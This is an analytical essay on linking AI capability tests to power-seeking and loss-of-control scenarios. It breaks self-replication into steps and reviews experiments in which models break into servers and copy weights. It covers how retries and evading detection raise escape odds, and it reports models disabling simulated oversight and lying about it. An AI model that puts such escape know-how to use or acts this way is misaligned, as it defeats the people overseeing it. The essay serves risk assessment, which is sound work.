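# Linking measured AI capabilities to scenarios of power-seeking behaviour

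## What power-seeking scenarios assume and what capability tests measure

In the study of AI risk, power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence, or resisting shutdown, because these things help with almost any goal. Researchers worry that it could end in loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Two kinds of work bear on how serious this danger is. Philosophers, AI researchers and policy analysts have written scenarios of how an AI system could gain power against its developers' wishes, and AI companies, government institutes and academics run tests to find out what a particular system can do. The scenarios assume abilities such as planning over long periods, breaking into computers and persuading people, and the tests measure something like those abilities. Little has been written about whether a given test result makes a given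 scenario more believable.

### Why an AI system might seek power

Power-seeking scenarios usually start from instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. His thesis is that some subgoals are useful for nearly any final goal. A system running a company or proving theorems will generally do better with more money, more computing power and more ways to act, and it can do neither job once it is switched off. So a system could hoard resources or resist shutdown without malice and without valuing power for its own sake. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical result consistent with this thesis. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for agents that learn by trial and error against a numerical reward, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep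 a wide range of options open.

That theorem concerns optimal behaviour, but a trained model may be far from optimal and may not have a stable goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, acknowledges that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have.

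Joe Carlsmith thinks people often describe instrumental convergence too vaguely, as he says he did in earlier work. Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent might have better things to do. He therefore lists three sets of conditions that an AI system has to meet before the worry about power-seeking applies, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

The first set concerns agency. The system must be able to search through plans, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out. Its plan must also determine what it actually does, since a language model might be able to plan but produce a given output by some other process. It must follow the plan long enough to complete it. Its search must also find an option that involves taking power, which requires it to understand the world and its own place in it well enough.

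Power-seeking scenarios also assume that at least some of the system's motivations concern outcomes in the world, and that these motivations extend far enough into the future for gaining power to be useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help in principle, but the system would not have time to get it by hacking and then use it.

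Carlsmith gives most of his attention to the third set, incentives. The system's best option for seizing power has to look better, by its own criteria, than its best option that doesn't involve seizing power. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system and thinks she has a 50% chance of success. If she succeeds, she gets roughly $10 million but has to live on the run under another name. If she fails, she might face no consequences or might be arrested. Her decision depends on what Carlsmith calls satisfaction (how content she is in her job), ambition (how much she wants $10 million on those terms), inhibition (how much she minds lying and stealing), and failure aversion (how much she fears getting caught).

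Capability affects whether a system would try to take power, because it changes the odds of success. Carlsmith reads much of the classic literature as resting on an extreme case, in which a superintelligent system could take over the world easily and by many different routes. Such a system need hardly consider failure, and it can pick a route that its inhibitions don't rule out. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough to make it try. A weaker system might or might not try, and the motivations that restrained one model might not restrain a more capable successor. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default, since companies are trying to build systems that can carry out week-long projects and run businesses. He finds the argument about incentives much less clear.

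### What counts as losing control

Carlsmith's conditions describe a system that works against the people responsible for it, but people can also lose control of AI without such opposition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines loss of control as passive when people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and as active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Active loss of control can happen because someone designed or instructed the systems to behave this way, or because the behaviour arose unintentionally. Most research concerns the active, unintended kind, which includes power-seeking. Capability tests are less informative about passive loss of control, which depends mainly on how much people delegate to AI.

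Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two influential definitions of loss of control, which differ in how bad an event has to be. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, systems must operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An ordinary mishap can therefore meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, which fits the code's definition if read literally but clearly does not fit the report's.

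To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. The lost database is one. Another is an unrequested purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, though possible, to contain. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People do eventually pull the systems offline, but recovery is slow.
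- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

They do not regard deviation as loss of control proper, based on their review of 130 works. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a threshold that the US government has used for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded range and four in the strict range, and the least damaging came to roughly $30 billion.

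The scheme is rough. Stix and colleagues define the degrees by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but they used the same economic estimate for both, so in practice they measured one thing. The scenarios that experts choose to write down also don't show how often each degree would occur. The distinction between degrees is still useful for matching tests to scenarios, because a system needs very little ability to delete a database but a great deal to withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

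### What the tests measure

Testers use a few basic formats. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with a scoring rule, so that different models' results are comparable. An agent task gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach, and the tester scores what the model achieves. A simulated environment imitates a place where the model might work, such as a company network with files and messages, and lets the tester watch what the model does with opportunities that would be dangerous in reality. These formats often overlap, since many benchmarks consist of agent tasks and many agent tasks run inside a simulation.

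A test result in any format can concern an AI system's capability, propensity or affordances. For an AI assistant in an office, capability is what it can do when it tries, such as writing a message that gets a colleague to hand over a password. Its propensity is how often it would write such a message without being asked. Its affordances are the tools, permissions and access that people have given it, and the relevant one here is an email account to send from. (Stix and colleagues list permissions separately; an assistant might be able to open the mail program but have authority only to read.) However capable the assistant is, it won't send the message if it has no email account or never tries.

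The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same division to loss of control as a whole, which would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment environment that gives them access and opportunity. A system that runs on cloud infrastructure might have the access it needs to create new computing resources for itself, but a customer service chatbot does not, however capable its underlying model is.

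Carlsmith's conditions fall unevenly across this division. The ability to make plans and follow them through is a capability that testers can measure fairly directly. Whether plans drive the system's behaviour, and which outcomes it favours, are matters of propensity. No single test covers incentives, because they depend on both the outcomes the system favours and its chance of success, which in turn depends on its capabilities and access.

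Testers can also mix up the categories accidentally. In one set of experiments described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. This is good evidence that those models could disable oversight of that simple kind, but much weaker evidence about how often they would do so under normal instructions, because the wording pushed them towards it. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a model that does not act on such an opportunity may have had no inclination to, or may not have known how.

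The three can also affect one another. Stix and colleagues warn that an advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances and permissions. Its ability to persuade would then loosen a restriction the developer had relied on.

### Why scores and scenarios do not yet meet

Uuk and colleagues found that many evaluations report performance without connecting it to the risk of losing control of AI. They also found that most threat models, which describe step by step how harm could come about, present high-level arguments or speculative scenarios, with little systematic evidence that AI systems have the properties the threat models assume.

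Leonard Dung argues, in Uuk and colleagues' summary, that people can build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and that they will build them because no actor can hold back alone. He also argues that some of these systems will be misaligned because alignment is so hard, and that misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity because power is useful for most objectives. Each premise is open to dispute, and evidence about current systems is relevant to the first, that such systems can be built. But a score of 60 or 90 per cent on a hacking benchmark would not settle it, because the premise includes no threshold for how much hacking ability disempowerment would take.

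Uuk and colleagues extracted eight properties from this literature: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the system earns its reward), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. They then rated 19 experimental studies, none of which supported more than a weak judgement that a property is present. They declined to combine the ratings into a verdict on loss of control. In the threat models, these properties are necessary, but nobody has shown that all eight together would be enough for loss of control, and no validated model specifies how they combine.

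Stix and colleagues ran into the same obstacle a year earlier. They found no consensus on which capabilities loss of control requires, which smaller skills make up each capability, or the level at which each becomes dangerous. The problem is worse for combinations of capabilities, because developers usually set thresholds for one capability at a time. Stix and colleagues therefore left capabilities and propensities aside and advised policymakers to restrict where AI systems operate and what they may access. This advice is sensible for reducing risk now, but it does not help interpret test results.

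The more official assessments agree about the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in the evidence. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes loss-of-control risk assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It adds that recent experiments on topics such as replication and shutdown resistance offer early evidence about component capabilities, but should not count as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

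### Who now asks for the link

The strongest demand comes from European regulation. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggest that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape what is expected of developers worldwide.

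What the Code requires comes close to a description of the missing work. For each risk, signatories must:

1. write scenarios in which the risk materialises;
2. test the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects;
3. model the pathways by which the harm could come about, building on the scenarios;
4. estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words;
5. decide whether the risk is acceptable, and hold back the model if it is not.

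For loss of control, that decision must rest on measurable tiers. Signatories define these tiers by model capabilities and may add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. Signatories write the scenarios and set the tiers themselves, so the Code requires them to link capabilities to scenarios but does not provide the link.

Developers had already begun to make commitments in their own safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares frameworks from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated April to September 2025. Companies revise these frameworks often. In the versions that Stix and colleagues examined, several had thresholds that plausibly bear on loss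 of control, but the companies had not framed them in those terms and used quite different measures. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A comparable Google DeepMind threshold was whether a system had already been used to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. A tester could try to measure the first before release but could observe the second only after the fact. Neither threshold identifies which step in a loss-of-control scenario becomes possible for a system that passes it.

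To link test results to a power-seeking scenario, an analyst first needs a scenario specific enough to be wrong. The analyst then breaks it into steps, each of which must succeed for the scenario to continue, and works out what capabilities each step requires and at what level. The difference between what a step requires and what tests show a system can do is the capability gap. Together with evidence on propensity and affordances, these gaps support a judgement about whether the system could carry out the scenario today. An early omission undermines the rest of the analysis. For example, if the analyst overlooks an easier route, a wide gap at one step is falsely reassuring. Finally, the analyst estimates how long the judgement will hold as newer models arrive.

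## Breaking a scenario into steps, with self-replication as the example

Engineers who build reactors and aircraft routinely break a possible accident into the events that would have to lead up to it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, discuss how AI developers could adapt these methods. They want developers to combine scenario building, which maps the causal path from a source of danger to a harm, with risk estimation, which assigns that path a likelihood and a severity. They complain that, in published estimates of AI risk, the choice of what to measure depends more on which tests exist than on any scenario. They also warn against mistaking a capability score, which is an input to a risk model, for the model's output.

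### Working back from the end state

The analyst starts by choosing an end state, which determines how many steps the scenario has. It is far easier for a model to make one copy of itself than to keep copies running for a year while a company searches for them. The analyst then works backwards, asking at each point what must already have happened.

Engineers call the resulting diagram a fault tree. The unwanted outcome sits at the top, and the branches below it meet at AND or OR junctions. An AND junction requires every branch to succeed, so one failure blocks the path, while an OR junction requires only one branch to succeed. For example, a model that cannot rent a server might break into one, so the analyst can conclude little from a failed test of renting without a result on breaking in as well.

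For each step, the analyst records the capability it requires, the level required, and the test used as a proxy for that capability. To rent a server, for example, a model has to open an account, pass the provider's identity checks and pay. The level required depends on the provider, since one provider may require only a card number and another a passport. The test might use a mock-up of a provider's website, which is safer than using a real one but may also be easier to get past. The level is the hardest of the three to specify because, as Stix and colleagues found, researchers disagree about the level at which each capability becomes dangerous.

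### Two lists of ingredients

A quicker method is to list the properties a dangerous system would need, without arranging them into steps. Uuk and colleagues drew their eight properties from threat models of power-seeking. The EU's Code of Practice has a longer list, which *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sets out as 13 capabilities and nine propensities. *Bench-2-CoP* checked public benchmarks against this list and found no questions on self-replication. Uuk and colleagues leave out items such as discriminatory bias and knowledge of chemical weapons, which are on the Code's list because it serves every large-scale risk the Code covers, but these differences matter less than the others.

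| Subject | Uuk and colleagues' properties | The Code's list |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting alone | Agency | Autonomy, long-horizon planning and tool use, as separate capabilities |
| Copying itself | Autonomous replication | One capability, which also covers self-improvement and changing its own implementation |
| Influencing people | Persuasion and strategic deception, separately | One capability: manipulate, persuade or deceive |
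| Understanding its situation | Situational awareness | Self-reasoning |
| Resisting shutdown | Self-preservation | A propensity for harmful resistance or power-seeking |
| Pursuing the wrong thing | Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation | A propensity for misalignment with human intent |
| Breaking into computers | No entry | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Automating AI research | No entry | Automated AI research and development |

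The most serious gap in Uuk and colleagues' list is the lack of an entry for hacking, because so many scenarios depend on it. They also describe their properties as capability-focused, but they define self-preservation as an attempt to resist shutdown. Whether a system makes that attempt is a propensity, and the Code classifies it as one. The Code's weakness is that it combines separate capabilities, such as self-replication and self-improvement, in a single entry. A model could copy itself without improving itself, so a test of copying only partly covers that entry.

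Neither list orders the properties, sets a level for each, or allows for alternatives. The threat models treat all eight properties as necessary, which is too strict, at least for replication. For example, a model could get into a computer by persuading someone to hand over a password, but it could also find a technical flaw, which requires no persuasion.

### A model that copies itself and keeps running

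Suppose the end state is that copies of a model run on computers outside its developer's control, and go on running although people try to remove them. Four steps lead there, and all four must succeed:

1. The model obtains its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model, along with the software that lets it use tools.
2. It obtains computers powerful enough to run them. It can rent these, which takes money and an account, or break into someone else's.
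3. It installs the copy on those computers and starts it.
4. It keeps the copy running, whether by escaping notice or by making new copies faster than people can delete the old ones.

The model must also try to do all this, which is a question of propensity. The results below come mainly from tests in which researchers told the model to copy itself, and they don't show how often it would do so unasked.

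How hard it is to obtain the weights depends on the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so this step takes almost no effort. Developers of closed models secure the weights against theft. Many of the most capable models are closed, so this first step is harder for them than for some much weaker models.

Researchers also define replication in ways that cover different parts of this path. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, and sets no minimum survival time for the replica. Uuk and colleagues' definition requires the model to both create and maintain its copies. A model could therefore be able to replicate under one definition but not the other.

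### Tests of the separate steps

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a benchmark built around steps much like these. It has 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining weights, replicating onto compute (installing and running a copy on other computers), obtaining resources, and persisting. In one task the model must pass identity checks for access to financial services, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

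*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an early result in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The model had ten attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any one of them worked. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them will solve such a task slightly more often than not. This may be the right measure for a step that a model can retry without anyone noticing, but it overstates the model's chances at a step where the first failure raises an alarm.

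AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 evaluations over a longer period. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. These are success rates across separate tasks. AISI did not measure how often a model could get from the first step to the last.

The successes were also spread unevenly across the steps. In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep access to them. Both of those steps are required, so a strong result on renting computers could not make up for weak results on them. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would involve completing several of them in sequence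 without being detected. AISI also reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

### Whole copies on a prepared machine

A month before RepliBench appeared, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems could already replicate. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes their tests of 32 systems, each of which combined an open-weight model with software for issuing commands. Each system had ten tries at making a running copy of itself, and 11 succeeded at least once. The best two each succeeded seven times. One whose model had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times.

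Pan and colleagues divided the task into four milestones: getting access to the target machine, transferring the files, starting the model, and starting the agent software. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the new model and the new agent answered requests. They also left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so that the system had to notice what was missing. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an earlier study of two models by the same group, some runs took over 30 steps of planning and action.

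But they made the first milestone easy by giving each system the credentials for a simplified login service, which allocated it a target with suitable hardware. The target was a container, a sealed-off software environment, on the same physical server. The system's own files included scripts for starting the model. Nobody tried to remove the copy afterwards.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier concluded from their own tests that their models posed little risk of replicating. Pan and colleagues think those tests fell short on elicitation, meaning that the prompting, tools and training did not draw out the models' full ability. They may be partly right. Their own software prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and to state what it still lacked, and they published its design. Their claim to have followed the same protocol as the companies is harder to accept. By their own comparison,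 getting access involved a bitcoin wallet in OpenAI's test and Google's real cloud platform in Google DeepMind's. The companies' tests were easier in another respect, because the companies' models had to install a different, small open model, while Pan and colleagues' systems had to copy themselves.

Uuk and colleagues compared Pan and colleagues' study with RepliBench, found that the results pointed in opposite directions, and rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative". Much of the conflict disappears when each result is matched to the step it tested. Pan and colleagues showed that some open models could copy themselves and start the copy once they had a suitable machine. RepliBench also covered how a model would get the machine and keep it. The results still conflict somewhat on installation, which the leading models AISI tested several months later struggled with. Pan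 and colleagues' use of a prepared target machine probably explains part of the difference, but the published results are not enough to settle the question.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, added the step of breaking into a server. Their agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to gain full control of the server, and install and start a copy of a language model there. It received one set of instructions and no human help. Each run had eight milestones, so the results show where runs failed as well as how many succeeded.

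Claude improved quickly across three generations, and open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba also improved quickly. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Gained full control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
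| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, after two predecessors had scored zero.

The oldest Claude model could break into these servers every time, so later models improved only on the steps after the break-in. An average over steps can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5's runs reached 84% of the milestones on average, but only 16% of the runs ended with a working copy.

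The success rates leave out refusals, which makes sense for a question about capability, but refusals were common. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. The samples are also small. The 19% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B comes from 9 successes in 47 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 33%.

The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a simple server and set up another developer's model, but not whether it can obtain closed weights.

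Air and colleagues also checked whether a copy could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B broke into a second server and produced a working replica in 9% of runs, and copies at the next stage did so in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B moved through a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, making three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. This shows that such a chain is possible, but a success rate can't be estimated from one completed chain.

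The test conditions were favourable to the model. Each server had a single, fairly simple flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally run. The application also stored the login details for the server, which real applications rarely do. The instructions named the target server, which already had the expensive graphics processors that a large model needs. Few servers on the internet have such hardware, and Air and colleagues expect that finding one that is both reachable and vulnerable would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, though they did not test this.

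They also didn't test whether the copies would persist if someone tried to remove them. They point out that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 security report. This suggests that copies could get a head start, but it doesn't show that they would survive once people were looking for them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test that comes closer, in which an automated process reclaims resources by repeatedly scaling down the services an agent has deployed. But that process is routine, whereas a security team could adapt as the agent changed its methods.

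Set against the four steps, the evidence is as follows.

| Step | What models have done in tests | What remains untested or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Open models copied their own weights (Pan and colleagues, Air and colleagues) | Taking a closed model's weights past its developer's real security |
| Obtain computers by renting | Among the strongest results in 2025 (AISI) | Real identity checks and payments |
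| Obtain computers by breaking in | Nearly every run with recent Claude models (Air and colleagues) | Finding suitable machines, and getting past active defences |
| Install and start the copy | Up to 70% in 2025 (Pan and colleagues) and 81% in 2026 (Air and colleagues) | Machines without suitable hardware |
| Keep it running | Among the weakest results in 2025 (AISI) | Survival while people search for the copies |

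No model in these experiments both escaped a developer's protected servers and survived long-term on computers it had found and obtained by itself. Air and colleagues are right that autonomous replication "is no longer hypothetical" if replication means copying to a vulnerable machine, but the end state chosen above requires much more.

Some developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and removed it from its safety thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

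### What multiplication does to a good score

Suppose that a scenario has 20 required steps and that a model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. Its chance of completing all 20 is 0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115, or about 1.2%.

To have an even chance of completing all 20 steps, the model would need to succeed at each step about 96.6% of the time (the twentieth root of 0.5). Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 96.6% makes overall success more than 40 times as likely in this scenario, though the same rise on a benchmark chart might look like the final gains on a nearly solved task.

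Air and colleagues' milestones give these rates for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The application was found in 96% of runs. Of those, 76% got the login details, 91% of the remainder logged in, and 97% of those took full control of the server. The agent then had to start a second agent to do the copying, which it did in only half of the remaining runs. Of those, 80% found the model files, and 75% of the runs that found them copied them. Every run that got this far ended with a working copy. Multiplying the rates gives 19%, the same as the overall result, even though only one rate is below 75%.

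The product exactly equals the overall success rate because each rate counts only the runs that had passed the previous milestone. RepliBench scores don't have this property, since its tasks are separate. Multiplying them could underestimate overall success, because a model that succeeds at one step has probably understood something that helps with the next. It could also overestimate it, because a model may reach a late step with its working memory nearly full or with its own earlier mistakes to fix. Air and colleagues used a second agent with the Qwen models because one agent might run out of working memory.

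Retries can change the result even more than these dependencies do. If the model notices every failure and can try each step once more with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1.2% to about 44%. A scenario with many steps is therefore much less reassuring if the steps are easy to repeat. Alternative routes also help the model. If it has a 40% chance of renting a computer and an independent 30% chance of breaking into one, its chance of getting a computer by at least one route is 58%.

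The model, or many copies of it, might also repeat the whole attempt. With a 1.2% chance each time, 100 independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0115)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.69, or about 69%.

Real tries are not independent. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and they may all meet the same obstacle. In the extreme case, the 1.2% might mean that the model always succeeds against 1.2% of networks and never against the rest. A hundred tries against one network would then be no better than a single try. Dependence between tries can also help the model, if it learns from its earlier mistakes.

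Each try also takes time and computing power, and a failed one may alert people who can fix the flaw or shut the model down. Suppose that each failure carries a 5% chance of detection and that detection prevents any further tries. The chance of ever succeeding then falls from 69% to about 19%, however many tries the model had planned. A useful estimate therefore needs the chance of detection at each step, and a test that records only whether the model completed the task does not measure this. Touzet and colleagues call for models that represent such dependencies explicitly, and Bayesian networks are one way to do this.

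### Starting from the controls instead

All this arithmetic assumes that the analyst has found the right steps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from the surrounding system instead. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. Older methods work well when engineers can trace an accident to a broken component. Barrett and colleagues argue that those methods fit AI poorly because AI systems learn and adapt, and because a system can do harm even when each of its parts works as intended.

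STPA has four stages. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then models who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The third stage is to identify control actions that would be unsafe if taken, left out or mistimed, and the fourth is to work out how each of these could happen.

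For replication, a hazard might be a copy of the model running without the developer's knowledge. The controls would include the software that flags large file transfers, the team that reads its warnings, and the engineers who can cut a server off. An STPA analyst would ask how the team could receive a correct warning and still do nothing. The team could plausibly mistake the transfer for ordinary work, because AI companies routinely move large models between servers. A fault tree that lists only what the model must do could easily omit this possibility, even though it affects whether the model needs any skill at concealment.

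STPA doesn't produce a probability, and a higher hacking score would not by itself change the analysis. Barrett and colleagues limit their work to a simple type of control system that is already in operation. They exclude systems with several AI agents and systems that improve themselves, and they leave open whether the framework would apply to much more advanced AI. They also don't address whether the AI is aligned. Touzet and colleagues list both STPA and fault trees as tools for building scenarios, and it seems sensible to combine them, using STPA to find branches that the fault tree missed.

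Stix and colleagues avoid the problem of levels by looking at what people can decide directly: the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. They ask whether the deployment context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure there could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, they ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. They would set permissions at the minimum the task requires, and weigh the convenience of less human oversight against its risks.

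The fault tree shows why limiting access can work even when the model's capability level is unknown. If a required step depends on an affordance that the model lacks and cannot get, the model has no chance of completing that path, whatever its scores on the other steps. Limits on access would also help with accidents that involve no power-seeking. Stix and colleagues expect some malfunctions even if researchers solved alignment.

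But affordances can change. A model that can break into other machines may gain access that nobody gave it, so people still need to know something about its capabilities before they can trust limits on its access. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that commercial pressure also works against tight limits. They expect companies and governments to give AI systems broader access because that makes them more useful.

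The approach is weakest for open-weight models. Once a developer has released the weights, whoever downloads them decides where the model runs and what it can access. The Qwen models that copied their own weights in Air and colleagues' experiment were all open-weight.

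## Planning and long autonomous tasks

Suppose a model has copied itself to a rented server and its developer is searching for it. It could make more copies immediately, which would protect it if the first one failed but make it easier to notice, or it could wait. If a provider closes one of its accounts, it has to work out whether the provider is suspicious or a payment failed. Meanwhile, the security team is changing its methods. A model that managed all this for two days and then lost track of its accounts would probably fail.

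In a scenario like this, a planner has to keep its work coherent for weeks and recover from its own errors, including some it cannot undo. It also has to anticipate opponents and choose between strategies when it won't learn for a long time, if ever, which one was right. Much of this falls under what Uuk and colleagues call agency, which they divide into autonomy, goal complexity and generality. They rated the evidence for agency as "weakly plausible", but they reviewed only systems available up to mid-2025, and tests of long tasks have changed a great deal since then.

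### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

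1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
2. The model attempts each task six times, using tools and working within a limit on time and text.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.
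4. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The fit uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the curve depends on ratios between task lengths. It can be written as

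p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and k equal to 1. It has an 80% chance on a 4-hour task and a 50% chance on a 16-hour one. On a task of 160 hours, or four working weeks, the formula gives about 9%. That last number extends the curve far beyond the tasks behind it, so it illustrates the formula and should not be taken as a forecast.

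The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

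The result measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only some of these tasks.

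A 50% success rate is also too low for a step where a single failure would expose the model. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. So nobody has good measurements of how long a task models can complete with the reliability that a cautious attempt to escape control would need.

### The latest values

According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached an 80% horizon of about 4 hours by early 2026. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had already explained that most of the tasks behind the original calculations took people 8 hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. When a model succeeds at nearly every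 task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half.

The choice of tasks affects the estimates below 16 hours too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task collection, its estimates for the same models changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

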